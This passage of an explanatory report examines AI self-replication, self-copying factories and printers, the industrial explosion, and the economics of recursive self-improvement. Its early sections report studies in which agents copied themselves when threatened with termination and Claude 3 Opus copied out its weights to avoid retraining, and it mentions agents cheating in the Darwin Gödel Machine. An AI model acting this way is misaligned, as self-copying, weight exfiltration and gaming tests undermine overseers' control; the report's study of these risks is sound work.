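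### Smaller machines and untested steps

The shortage of suitable machines matters less as smaller models improve. Qwen3.6-27B ran on a single A100, an older data-centre chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour. With each weight rounded to half a byte, the model would take up about 14 GB and fit in the memory of a high-end gaming computer, though Air and colleagues did not test it on one.

In October 2026 Anthropic warned that AI models might soon replicate themselves without access to data centres. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and stronger models could replicate from start to finish in Anthropic's simplified tests, while models with fewer than 30 billion weights struggled to complete the process. This roughly matches the Palisade results, in which a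 model of that size succeeded in a third of the attempts it did not refuse. But Anthropic had removed some security steps from its tests, so replicating was easier than it would be for an agent outside them.

None of these newer tests covers the whole chain either. The agents didn't have to earn the money for their machines, search the internet for targets or survive a serious effort to remove them. No public result shows a closed model obtaining its own weights from its developer's protected servers and running them elsewhere.

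Experiments may never settle the question completely, because a fully realistic test would mean releasing a self-copying system onto machines without their owners' consent, which no responsible researcher would do. Uuk and colleagues make this point about dangerous abilities in general, and warn against treating a lack of realistic evidence as proof that an ability is absent.

### Copying without instructions

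An agent that can copy itself may never try to unless someone asks it to. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes a test in which the instructions don't mention replication. The agent manages a service on a cluster, a group of machines under common control software, and has to deal with heavy demand or limited resources. The researchers observe whether it starts copies of itself.

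*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Air and colleagues, 2025) applied similar pressures to more than 20 agents, including the threat of termination, and reported that over half of the models attempted to replicate. Many of these attempts may have been ordinary administration rather than efforts to escape control, since administrators routinely start more instances of a program when demand is high, and the agents had tools for doing so. Even so, the attempts could leave an operator with copies that nobody had approved.

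A February 2026 update to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) added a scenario in which the agent is repeatedly threatened with termination. The update defines self-replication as deploying a complete, working replica on other machines without human supervision. This definition is stricter than that of the first Fudan study, which counted a second copy on the same machine. The update covers 13 models across its various risk tests, including closed ones such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. A closed model can't fully meet the definition in an outsider's test, because the tester can't access its weights.

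AISI reported in December 2025 that it had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. However, the second Fudan study describes cases in which an agent working on another task learned of plans to shut it down and copied itself without being explicitly told to. What a model has learned about its situation may greatly affect whether it copies itself. Air and colleagues cite a controlled 2024 experiment in which Claude 3 Opus had learned from training documents that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It copied out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, depending on the conditions, versus 0.5% in the control condition.

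## Could machines also copy their own hardware?

Software copies stop multiplying when the chips run out. Suppose an agent that needs two chips can use a data centre with 100,000 of them, and every copy makes another copy each hour. The copies fill the data centre within 16 hours, and after that a new copy can run only if another program frees up chips. More efficient software would fit more copies onto the same chips, but to keep growing without limit, the population needs machines that make chips, and machines that make those machines. Von Neumann's theoretical machine avoided this problem because it floated among ready-made parts.

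A self-copying machine's closure is the share of its own parts, by mass or by number, that it can make without outside supply. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the survey by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, divides the problem into processing all the system's materials (matter closure), generating enough energy in the right forms (energy closure) and controlling the whole process (information closure). Somebody has to supply anything the machine can't make. Engineers call these imports "vitamin parts", after vitamin C, which people have to get from food although most other vertebrates can make their own.

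### NASA's lunar factory

In the summer of 1980, a small team in a NASA study designed a factory that would copy itself on the Moon. The study's report, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), describes a 100-tonne "seed" that unfolds into a disc 120 metres across under a canopy of solar cells. Robots dig up lunar soil, a chemical plant separates it into useful substances, a fabrication section casts and cuts parts, and more robots assemble them. The factory produces another 100 tonnes of factory equipment in one working year.

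Earlier studies had estimated closure of 90% to 96% for space factories that did not copy themselves. If the lunar factory reached 96%, each copy would need 4 tonnes of parts from Earth. Ten doublings turn one factory into 1,024, so the 1,023 copies would need about 4,100 tonnes of imports. That is a twenty-fifth of the copies' total mass, but unless closure is complete, each doubling needs twice the imports of the one before. The tenth alone would need 2,048 tonnes. If rockets could deliver only 400 tonnes a year, the factories could build only 100 copies a year, however many there were.

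For this reason the team aimed higher than 96%. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the team's goal was 100% closure of materials, parts and energy, including making chips on site, though people on Earth might still provide some of the control.

The last few percent are expensive because of rare elements. If an element makes up a share O of the product and a share I of the soil, and the chemical plant recovers a fraction E of it, then each kilogram of product requires

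O / (E × I)

kilograms of soil. Lunar soil is about 13% iron but only 14 parts per million copper. With the study's recovery rate of 93%, a machine that is 10% iron needs less than a kilogram of soil per kilogram for its iron, while a machine that is 1% copper needs about 750 kilograms for its copper. The team therefore specified aluminium wire, insulated with threads of melted rock. Its design used only 18 elements and needed 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory. A factory with the same mix of materials as American industry would have needed almost 3,000. In every case that Freitas and Gilbreath considered, the first 90% of closure took 14 kilograms or less.

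The study's numbers are rough. The subsystems add up to between 63 and 146 tonnes, excluding the chip-making plant. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, an appendix to the study, puts that plant at 7 tonnes, citing a personal communication. The appendix also estimates that the factory would have about a million parts, so its casting robot would have to shape a mould roughly every 30 seconds for a year. To prove that the factory could make every part, the team would have needed a complete parts list, which it thought would take tens of thousands of hours to compile. Instead it argued that full closure was plausible because the factory could make each general class of part, such as bolts, wheels and pipes.

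The study allows two calendar years for each working year, presumably because a solar-powered factory on the Moon is in darkness half the time. Unpacking takes the first working year. After that, the number of factories doubles every working year if each builds its own copy. If they all work on the same copy, N factories finish it in 1/N of a working year and the new factory immediately helps build the next one, so their number grows about 2.7-fold per working year.

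| Working years | Calendar years | Factories, each building its own copy | Factories, all building together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 12 | 32 | 227 |
| 11 | 22 | 1,024 | 33,617 |
| 16 | 32 | 32,768 | 4,989,205 |

The report's statement that output could reach about a million tonnes a year in "just 10 years" assumes the faster schedule and counts only working years. That is 20 calendar years, and on the slower schedule output would reach about 51,000 tonnes a year in the same time. Neither schedule could continue for long, because about 3 billion factories would cover the whole Moon, and simple doubling would produce that many in about 65 years.

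NASA's head at the time, Robert Frosch, had said in 1979 that the necessary development might take a decade or so. He left when the administration changed in 1981, and *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reports that NASA's new leadership did not fund the plan. A later proposal, *Bootstrapping Space Industry*, would start with much less, landing about 12 tonnes of remotely operated equipment that can make only some of its own parts. That share would increase in steps over about 20 years.

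### What people have built

A 3D printer has come closest to spreading by copying its own parts. The RepRap project, which began at the University of Bath in 2005, gives away designs for a printer that prints many of its own plastic parts. The project describes the result as a kit of itself, which a person still has to assemble. RepRap puts the printed share at 70%. A later design called Snappy reaches 73% by volume because it replaces belts and bearings with printed gears. The motors, electronics, heated nozzle and printing plastic come from elsewhere. The project hopes to print circuits eventually, but the chips would still have to be made elsewhere.

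Jones, Haufe and colleagues (2011), in *RepRap*, estimated that people had built about 4,500 of the machines in two and a half years. If all of them had descended from one printer, the population would have doubled every two and a half months. But it grew only because people wanted printers and bought the parts the machines couldn't make. According to Hackaday's *Getting It Right by Getting It Wrong* (2016), hardly any owners printed another machine, because a mass-produced printer costs much less than a home-made one. Specialised factories usually outperform a machine designed to make everything, including itself, so a self-copying industry is more plausible than a self-copying machine.

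Other experiments make assembly easy by starting from complicated parts. In 2005 Victor Zykov, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Cornell University built robots out of 10-centimetre cubes, each with a motor, magnets and a processor. A tower of four cubes could bend, pick up more cubes and stack them into a second tower in about two and a half minutes. The researchers supplied finished cubes at fixed points and power through the table. In 2025 a group that included Lipson, now at Columbia University, demonstrated robots that grow by picking up motorised bars with magnetic ends. One robot used an extra bar as a walking stick and went downhill about two-thirds faster, so it improved as well as grew, although people had made the bars.

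Xenobots use living cells as parts. Sam Kriegman, Josh Bongard and colleagues reported in 2021 that small clumps of frog cells, swimming in a dish of loose ones, pushed some of the loose cells into piles. After about five days, the larger piles became swimming clumps that could do the same. Round clumps produced at most two further generations, but a computer search found that C-shaped clumps could extend this to four. Their offspring were still round, because the process doesn't pass on a description of the C. The researchers also had to supply fresh cells for every generation. Those cells already contain all the complicated machinery, and the clump only gathers them.

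### Chips

Chips are the hardest part of the hardware to make without outside help. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes the engineer George Friedman, who observes that many tonnes of equipment produce only a few ounces of chips, so chips top everyone's list of "vitamin parts", the parts a self-copying machine gets from outside. One chip plant can supply thousands of factories, so building a plant into every copy would be wasteful.

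Chipmaking equipment has become far more complicated since 1980. The most advanced chips depend on lithography machines that print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes these machines. Each one has more than 100,000 parts from thousands of suppliers and weighs about 180 tonnes, more than NASA's whole lunar factory. A chip factory also needs machines to deposit, etch and inspect layers, along with very pure silicon, gases and chemicals.

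A replicator could use simpler chips, as NASA's design assumed. But a large AI model, which might now control a factory without people, would run very slowly on chips from 1980. Using such a model to improve information closure therefore makes matter closure harder, because the replicator would have to make more advanced chips.

New chip plants take years to build. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC began building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024.

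AI does shorten part of the design work. AlphaChip, a Google system published in 2021, learned to arrange a chip's circuit blocks on its surface. Google says the system can produce a layout in hours, where engineers took weeks or months, and has used it for several generations of its own AI chips. Other researchers dispute whether it beats good conventional software. AlphaChip's two lead developers, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, founded Ricursive Intelligence in 2025 to automate much more of chip design, so that AI could design better chips, which could then train better AI.

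Suppose a new chip takes two years to design and another year to manufacture and test. If AI cut the design time to a month, the chip would arrive after 13 months instead of 36. A better design also gets more computing out of every wafer, the silicon disc on which a plant makes chips, so total compute could rise without any new plants. But faster chip design wouldn't speed up building plants or installing lithography machines, and a plant already at full capacity can't process more wafers just because designs arrive sooner.

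### The industrial explosion

The most ambitious version of hardware replication relies on many machines working together rather than one that copies itself. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) argue in *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note for the Oxford-based organisation Forethought, that advanced AI could turn the whole of industry into a self-copying system. Many kinds of machine, in many factories, would together produce more of every kind. Human-run industry already shows that such a system can have full closure, since earlier factories produced the equipment in today's factories.

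They expect growth in three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold by improving individual work, running firms better and moving office workers into manual jobs. Then robots replace the workers. Finally, very small machines build things almost atom by atom. For comparison, Overcoming Bias' *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* puts the doubling time of the industrial-era economy at about fifteen years.

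Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling time of a fully automated industry in two ways. American manufacturers produce roughly a dollar of value a year for every two dollars of buildings and equipment, so they would need about two years to produce the equivalent of those buildings and equipment. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less. Davidson and Hadshar also estimate how long a robot would take to pay for itself. A humanoid that costs $100,000 and does the work of six people earning $40,000 each would take only five months. After adding the cost of new factories and adjusting for cheaper planning, they again arrive at about a year. They call these estimates rough, and their appendix ends with a more cautious estimate of a "few years".

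Growth could then speed up, because production usually gets cheaper with experience. For the economy as a whole, costs halve after about three doublings of output. If robots followed the same pattern, three doublings of a year each would lead to three of six months each, then three of three months each. At that rate, infinitely many doublings would take only six years, so some other limit must stop the acceleration first. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that doubling times might bottom out at days or weeks, since fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. But flies and rats eat complex food made by other organisms, so their closure is low. A self-sufficient industry would also have to make its complex inputs from raw materials, as plants do.

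Energy sets a firmer limit than biology. NASA's design needs 1.7 megawatts to make 100 tonnes of factory in a working year, and its solar canopy weighs 22 tonnes. If the canopy takes an average amount of energy per tonne to make, building a second one would use the first one's entire output for about 11 weeks. Better management could not make that factory double in a week. That would require much lighter solar cells or manufacturing that uses much less energy, and the argument depends on the assumption that both will come with time.

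Construction time also slows growth. Suppose each working factory produces enough to build one more factory a year. If new factories opened immediately, their number would double about every eight months. If each opened three years after builders committed the materials, the number would double only every two years. Chip plants take about three years to build today, so they could slow an industry whose other parts grow faster. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that a single slow type of equipment could limit growth in this way.

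*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026), by Denain and Rivière of Epoch AI, estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Most went to research or marketing because they could do little useful work. A new robot factory takes at best six to nine months to build in China, and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest components are high-precision reducers, gearboxes that trade a motor's speed for force. If every existing reducer supplier served only humanoid makers, output could reach about 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand suddenly soared at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière consider 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible.

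Those figures assume that people run the expansion. Robots already do some of the work of building robots. Fanuc, a Japanese manufacturer, has used robotic arms to make more of them for over two decades, and the American company Figure announced in 2025 that its humanoids would help to assemble humanoids. But people still build the factories, and thousands of outside firms supply the components. Denain and Rivière expect robots to speed up their own production only after companies have deployed large numbers of capable ones, and they leave that effect out of their forecast.

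Davidson and Hadshar consider raw materials less of an obstacle, because past shortages have led to substitutes and better mining instead of stopping economic growth. The physicist Damon Binder, whom Moorhouse (2026) interviews in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, agrees that scarcity is not a hard barrier. Binder used tables of what each industry buys from every other to estimate how fast the economy could reproduce itself if labour were free, and also got a doubling time of about a year. His estimate includes the inputs that a calculation from robot prices leaves out. But a reader who reposted the interview objected that Binder's work makes such growth look possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. The estimate assumes free labour, which requires robots that can do nearly every physical job, and nobody has built those yet.

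## Would copying and improving together lead to runaway progress?

Factories take years to multiply, but AI software can improve on chips that already exist. Suppose a company runs 1,000 AI researchers on a fixed set of chips, and they find a way to run the same model with half the computing power. The company can then run 2,000 of them. If the 2,000 can halve the computing power again in less time than the first 1,000 needed, and the pattern continues, progress will keep speeding up. But people usually find the easiest savings first. If each halving takes longer than the last, even with twice as many researchers, progress will slow down.

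Companies already run AI researchers in large numbers. According to *2027*, a post on the blog therandomarchivist, about 30,000 research and engineering agents were active at once on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026. The company starts these copies, so they are not self-replicating, but the loop of copying and improving works the same way whoever starts them.

### A model of the loop

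Economists often describe research with an equation from Charles Jones's work on economic growth in 1995. Let A be software efficiency, meaning how much a given amount of compute can achieve, and let L be the number of researchers. Then

growth rate of A = c × Lᵃ × A^(−b),

where c is a constant that sets the starting pace. The exponent a measures what extra researchers add. If a is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if they often duplicate one another's work, a is lower. The exponent b measures how much harder ideas become. If b is 1, the same researchers progress half as fast each time efficiency doubles.

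When the researchers are AI systems on a fixed set of chips, L grows in proportion to A. Replacing L with A gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(a − b).

Progress therefore speeds up if a is larger than b and slows down if a is smaller. The returns parameter r, the ratio a/b, is the number of doublings of software efficiency gained from one doubling of cumulative research input. At r = 1, each doubling of efficiency adds just enough researchers to make up for new ideas becoming harder to find.

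The table shows how long successive doublings take if b is 1 and the first takes 12 months.

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Tenth | All ten (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12 months | 14.8 | 18.2 | 78 | 30 years |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.4 | 9.1 | 3.4 | 5.8 years |

At r = 1.2, efficiency would double infinitely many times in less than eight years, so some limit must stop the process first. At r = 0.7, efficiency still grows 1,000-fold, but over three decades.

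Whether progress speeds up depends only on r, but how sharply it speeds up also depends on the individual values of a and b. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, r is still 1.2, but the first three doublings take 12, 11.2 and 10.4 months.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds a delay between an improvement and the faster research that results from it. A company has to train and check a new model before the model can help build the next one. If that takes three months, each round lasts at least three months, and progress can keep speeding up only if each new model brings a bigger gain than the last. Improvements that need no retraining, such as a faster program for running the current model, can speed up research much sooner.

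### How large is r?

In most industries, ideas get harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Software may be different. Some published estimates of r for software are above 1, and others are below it.

In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated r for several kinds of software. Their estimate was about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and above 1 for some other fields, including computer vision, though with wide margins of error. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in a 2025 report for Forethought that AI feedback could overcome diminishing returns. A later Forethought model by Davidson and Thomas Houlden used values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. They concluded that, once AI had automated AI research, there was roughly a 60% chance of more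 than three years' worth of progress within one year. But their range for r includes both rapid acceleration and a marked slowdown.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate r from recent AI research. If efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the first growth rate divided by the second. They assume that both have roughly tripled each year, so

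r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1,

exactly on the border between speeding up and slowing down.

Other figures in the same paper would give quite different answers. The studies it lists estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows between 2.5-fold a year, for the initial training of the largest models, and tenfold a year, for the whole process of building a model. If research effort triples each year, r is between 0.8 and 2.1. Research effort is uncertain too, because outsiders can count a company's employees but can't easily tell how many do research, and no company publishes how much it spends on running AI for research.

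Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly, so they measure how much models have improved, subtract the improvement that extra training compute explains, and attribute the rest to better algorithms. Any error in the estimated effect of compute therefore causes an error in the estimate of algorithmic progress. All these estimates also come from years when staff and computing power were both growing quickly, so they provide little evidence of what would happen if the number of researchers grew a thousandfold while computing power stayed the same.

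### The need for experiments

AI researchers also need compute to try out their ideas. Suppose research input depends on the number of researchers L and on experiment compute E, both starting at 1, according to

research input = 1 / (0.5/L + 0.5/E).

If research input starts at 1, doubling the number of researchers raises it to 1.33, and having ten times as many raises it to 1.82. Even unlimited copies would only double it, because every researcher would end up waiting for experiments.

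This weakens the loop long before research input reaches its ceiling. At the start, 1% more researchers add only 0.5% to research input, so r would have to exceed 2 for progress to speed up. With ten times as many researchers, another 1% adds only 0.09%, and r would have to exceed 11. If research input were instead the simple average of L and E, ten times as many researchers would raise it to 5.5, and there would be no ceiling. The result depends on how well extra thought can substitute for experiments.

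Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried in 2025 to measure how well chips can substitute for researchers, using data from 2014 to 2024 on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Chips became cheaper relative to researchers' salaries over that period. If companies respond by buying many more chips per researcher, the two are probably good substitutes. Their main analysis found that chips and researchers were good substitutes, which would mean there is no firm ceiling on progress.

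They also ran a version in which they measured experiment compute by the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of the largest current models. Those models were growing rapidly, so much of the extra compute went into larger experiments rather than more of them. Here, researchers and compute were poor substitutes for each other, and a shortage of chips would hold back the loop. The conflict between the results is unresolved because nobody knows whether useful experiments have to grow along with the models. If researchers can learn what they need from small models, chips are much less of a constraint. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

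AI companies could provide better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. That would be expensive. A cheaper experiment would vary the amount of AI labour instead, and the cheapest option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The limit on experiments may also rise somewhat. More efficient algorithms reduce the computing needed for an experiment of a given size, so the same chips can run more of them. Better judgement also saves chip time. In the TasteVal tests, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much chip time as the human experts to reach the same scores, which on those tasks is like having more than twice as many chips. Companies can also buy more chips. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year,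 according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. But if experiments are the bottleneck, research can't grow faster than experiment compute for long, and progress would then depend on chip plants and their delays.

Moving compute from training to experiments would not help much. In 2024, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research compute for the final training of released models, and most of the rest was already going to experiments and other development work. METR did not expect a compute bottleneck at Anthropic in the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident of this.

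Some algorithms also work well only in large models, which makes training compute another possible limit. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula in which capability is

C = min(A, T) × T,

where T is training compute. Suppose T is 10. Raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A any further achieves nothing until T grows. They cite research by Hans Gundlach and colleagues showing that past progress has indeed favoured large scales, though not as strongly as in this formula.

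This makes impressive results on small models harder to interpret. Therandomarchivist reports that in one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra rewrote the training process for a small language model and cut its training time by an average of 43%. The test used short experiments on a single type of chip. A similar change might save much less time when training a large model, because its engineers have already spent years removing waste, or it might not work at that scale at all.

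### Is the feedback strong enough now?

Research can speed up without leading to runaway progress. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but the company was also adding staff and chips during that period. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI could keep accelerating progress if those inputs stopped growing. They call this a "self-sustaining acceleration", and reserve "intelligence explosion" for the mathematical extreme in which capability becomes infinite in a finite time.

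Their condition has three factors:

r × u × 6.5 > 1.

Here u is the proportional increase in research effort from a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The factor 6.5 is the number of points that models gain when algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), or about 4.5 points for each doubling. If r is 1, u has to exceed about 15%. At that rate, one doubling of efficiency improves the models enough to double research effort, so the next doubling takes no longer than the last. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Opus 4.7, so to reach this threshold it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

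Cunningham and colleagues know of almost no direct evidence for u, so they make a rough estimate. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic staff were reporting a fourfold gain in productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, because 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. A doubling of efficiency would then raise research effort by only about 48%. With b = 1 and no other growth in inputs, a doubling that took 12 months would be followed by one that took about 16 months.

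They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a lower one would put the feedback even further below the threshold. Time saved by employees also adds proportionally less to research, because chips and data matter too. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the gain per point has probably been rising. Anthropic's staff later reported that their productivity had doubled again within a few months. If that were accurate and counted fully towards research effort, a rise of less than 4.5 points over those months would mean the feedback had crossed the threshold. Self-reports are too unreliable to establish this.

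The conclusion also depends on r. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, r is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to 7% per point, below the 9% estimate. If productivity gains are twofold instead of fourfold, the estimate drops to 4%, below both thresholds. So the feedback was probably too weak to sustain itself when the paper came out in September 2026, but the data don't rule out that it was already strong enough.

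Even if the feedback becomes strong enough, it may speed up progress only temporarily. AI may improve some parts of model training much more than others, and the parts that improve least would then limit the overall gain. A routine that already runs at half the hardware's maximum speed can at best double in speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where results are easy to check, so AI research might accelerate without much effect on work that is harder to evaluate.

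In a 2026 guest essay on the blog Noahpinion, the futurist Ramez Naam estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham's figures of 15% and 9% imply a gap of less than a factor of two. Much of this difference could come from how much one trusts reported productivity gains. In a 2026 METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. With those numbers, Cunningham's formula gives feedback 3.5 to 7 times too weak. However, most of those workers did not work at the companies that use AI most heavily.

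Naam also points to OpenAI's data on real research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, its models succeeded without help 86% of the time. They reached 80% success at a task length of about 15 minutes, and that length was about the same in July 2026 as over the first seven months of the year. In METR's coding tests, the 80% length for Claude Mythos Preview was three hours. Extrapolating from newer models' index scores gives four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, 16 times as long as in OpenAI's own research. Naam's follow-up, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from Google as well as OpenAI to argue that the gap widened between June and October.

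This is good evidence that benchmark scores exaggerate how well AI can work alone. It's weaker evidence about how much AI speeds up research, because a model that needs help every 15 minutes can still save a researcher a lot of time. The tasks also differ, since benchmarks favour problems a program can grade, while researchers may give their AI the problems they are stuck on. Naam acknowledges that the comparison is not direct, and his follow-up uses little or no data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration.

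### Forecasts for 2027

METR's report changed forecasters' minds more than the economic models did. METR's own team had not expected a large acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, another close observer, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Zvi. In August 2025, METR had asked experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records of predictions) about a more extreme outcome in a pilot survey, a threefold acceleration in the growth of effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) by 2029. The median expert gave it a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

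The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, has moved its forecasts in both directions. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. A major reason was that the group now expected smaller speed-ups from partial automation. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, then expected full automation of coding around 2030, and that the new model put superintelligence in 2034.

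*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) moved the forecasts earlier again. All the project's forecasters now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. The term roughly means that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

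They calculate from METR's estimates that AI is now speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Under the most aggressive version of their August model, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4%.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to turn this figure into a date:

- If research taste keeps improving at its recent rate, the superhuman researcher arrives in July or September 2027.
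- If employees' self-reported productivity keeps growing exponentially, it arrives in mid-2028.
- If the automation levels that Anthropic publishes continue their trend, it arrives in late 2027.
- If they keep only the simulated futures from their model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November, the median date is February 2027. Requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May as well makes the date later.

Most of these methods extend short trends from the same company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The February date also comes from a small, extreme set of simulations. If the true acceleration were at METR's low end of 1.3, the same calculation would give an AI contribution of only about 1.2. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt these would change the main conclusions. They don't know why their earlier model was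 so far off. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks they were right to move their dates forward but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without people. According to therandomarchivist, he moved his best guess for full recursive self-improvement from 2028 to 2027 on 12 October, after the TasteVal results but before METR published its report. He had worried that models might become excellent programmers without learning which experiments were worth running. The TasteVal results show progress in choosing experiments, though mostly in saving chip time.

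Full automation of AI research would not necessarily lead to runaway progress. A company could replace all its researchers with AI, and new ideas could still become harder to find faster than its AI improves. One of the AI Futures methods, a simple model by Tom Davidson, predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if software progress runs away. Estimates of r and the experiments bottleneck differ on whether it would.

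### Can the parts sustain one another?

The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, doubts that improvements to separate parts will ever produce a self-sustaining process. He compares recursive self-improvement with attempts to make life from ordinary chemicals. After about 70 years, chemists can make many of a cell's components, but they can't combine them into a cell that maintains and copies itself. Reactions that work separately can interfere with each other. He describes an experiment in which adding another compound sharply reduced the yield of lipids, the fatty molecules in cell membranes.

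AI has similar problems, such as model collapse and cheating by agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Klainerman is right that progress on the parts does not prove the whole will work.

But AI companies already have a working process in which people and models together produce new models. They can automate one step at a time while the rest keeps running, so they don't have to assemble the whole from separate parts. The closest comparison in biology is replacing parts of a living cell, which biologists have done. In 2010, a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute put a chemically synthesised genome into an existing bacterial cell, which then reproduced under the new genome's control. Biologists still can't make the rest of the cell from scratch.

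Klainerman's standard is also stricter than runaway progress requires, at least at first. He requires a system that improves itself without human intervention, using only computing resources, power and data. In Cunningham's model, progress can accelerate by itself while a fixed number of people still do part of the work. Their work would limit progress later, once AI did almost everything else.

He also argues that optimisation can't explain great conceptual changes, because nobody could have written a scoring rule that led from Newton's mechanics to general relativity. Recent AI progress may not have needed many such changes. Cunningham and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge's argument that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really better data. AI can probably keep making improvements of that kind for a while. If those improvements run out and only a new idea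 would help, r will fall and progress will slow until a person or a machine finds one.

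## Would self-copying AI systems go on to improve themselves without people?

AI companies improve their models with engineers, data centres and large budgets. Copies of an agent running outside any developer's project, on machines they rent or have taken over, could still improve in two ways without anyone directing them. The first is selection, in which the copies that spread fastest gradually replace the rest. This doesn't require any understanding of how the system works, but it needs differences between copies and many generations. The second is redesign, in which a copy deliberately changes itself or builds a successor. This can work in a single step, but it takes skill, money and a reason to do it.

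### Do AI copies meet the conditions for evolution?

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin listed three conditions for evolution by natural selection: individuals vary, offspring resemble their parents, and some variants leave more offspring than others. The conditions don't require genes. Hendrycks (2023), of the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI systems will meet all three. He points out that web browsers already evolve in this sense, since developers imitate the successful ones and the others die out.

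The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites, shows how the conditions work together. Let z measure some trait, and let w be the number of copies that a system leaves. If offspring inherit the trait exactly, its average changes in one generation by

Cov(w, z) / w̄,

where Cov(w, z), the covariance, measures how strongly the trait goes together with leaving more copies, and w̄ is the average number of copies. Suppose half the systems have the trait (z = 1) and leave three copies each, while the other half lack it (z = 0) and leave one. The covariance is 0.5 and w̄ is 2, so the share with the trait rises by 0.25, from 50% to 75%. If all the systems are identical, the covariance is zero and nothing changes, however fast they multiply.

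Exact copying is therefore the most obvious obstacle. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses spread at different rates but have no source of variation. In living things, copying errors provide that variation. After repairs, cells like ours make at most about one error for every ten billion DNA letters they copy. Baker's yeast has about 12 million letters, so at most one new cell in about 800 has a mutation, but mutations still arise in a vat of yeast because it contains billions of cells. Software that checks its files makes practically no copying errors. Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks doesn't explain where the mutations would come from.

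Differences between copies would probably arise after copying, for example by the copies saving different notes, editing their own tools or rounding their weights to fit a cheaper chip. Most of these changes are much larger than a single-letter mutation in DNA, and an agent can make them on purpose.

A new copy inherits these changes only if it takes its parent's notes and edited scaffold with it. It then starts with what its parent learned, which living things mostly can't do, as the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary emphasises in its summary of recent work on AI evolution. Copies can also send useful notes to systems that are not their descendants. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection becomes less effective when lineages share improvements. The population may still improve quickly, because a good tool that every copy adopts within a day spreads faster than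 it could by inheritance.

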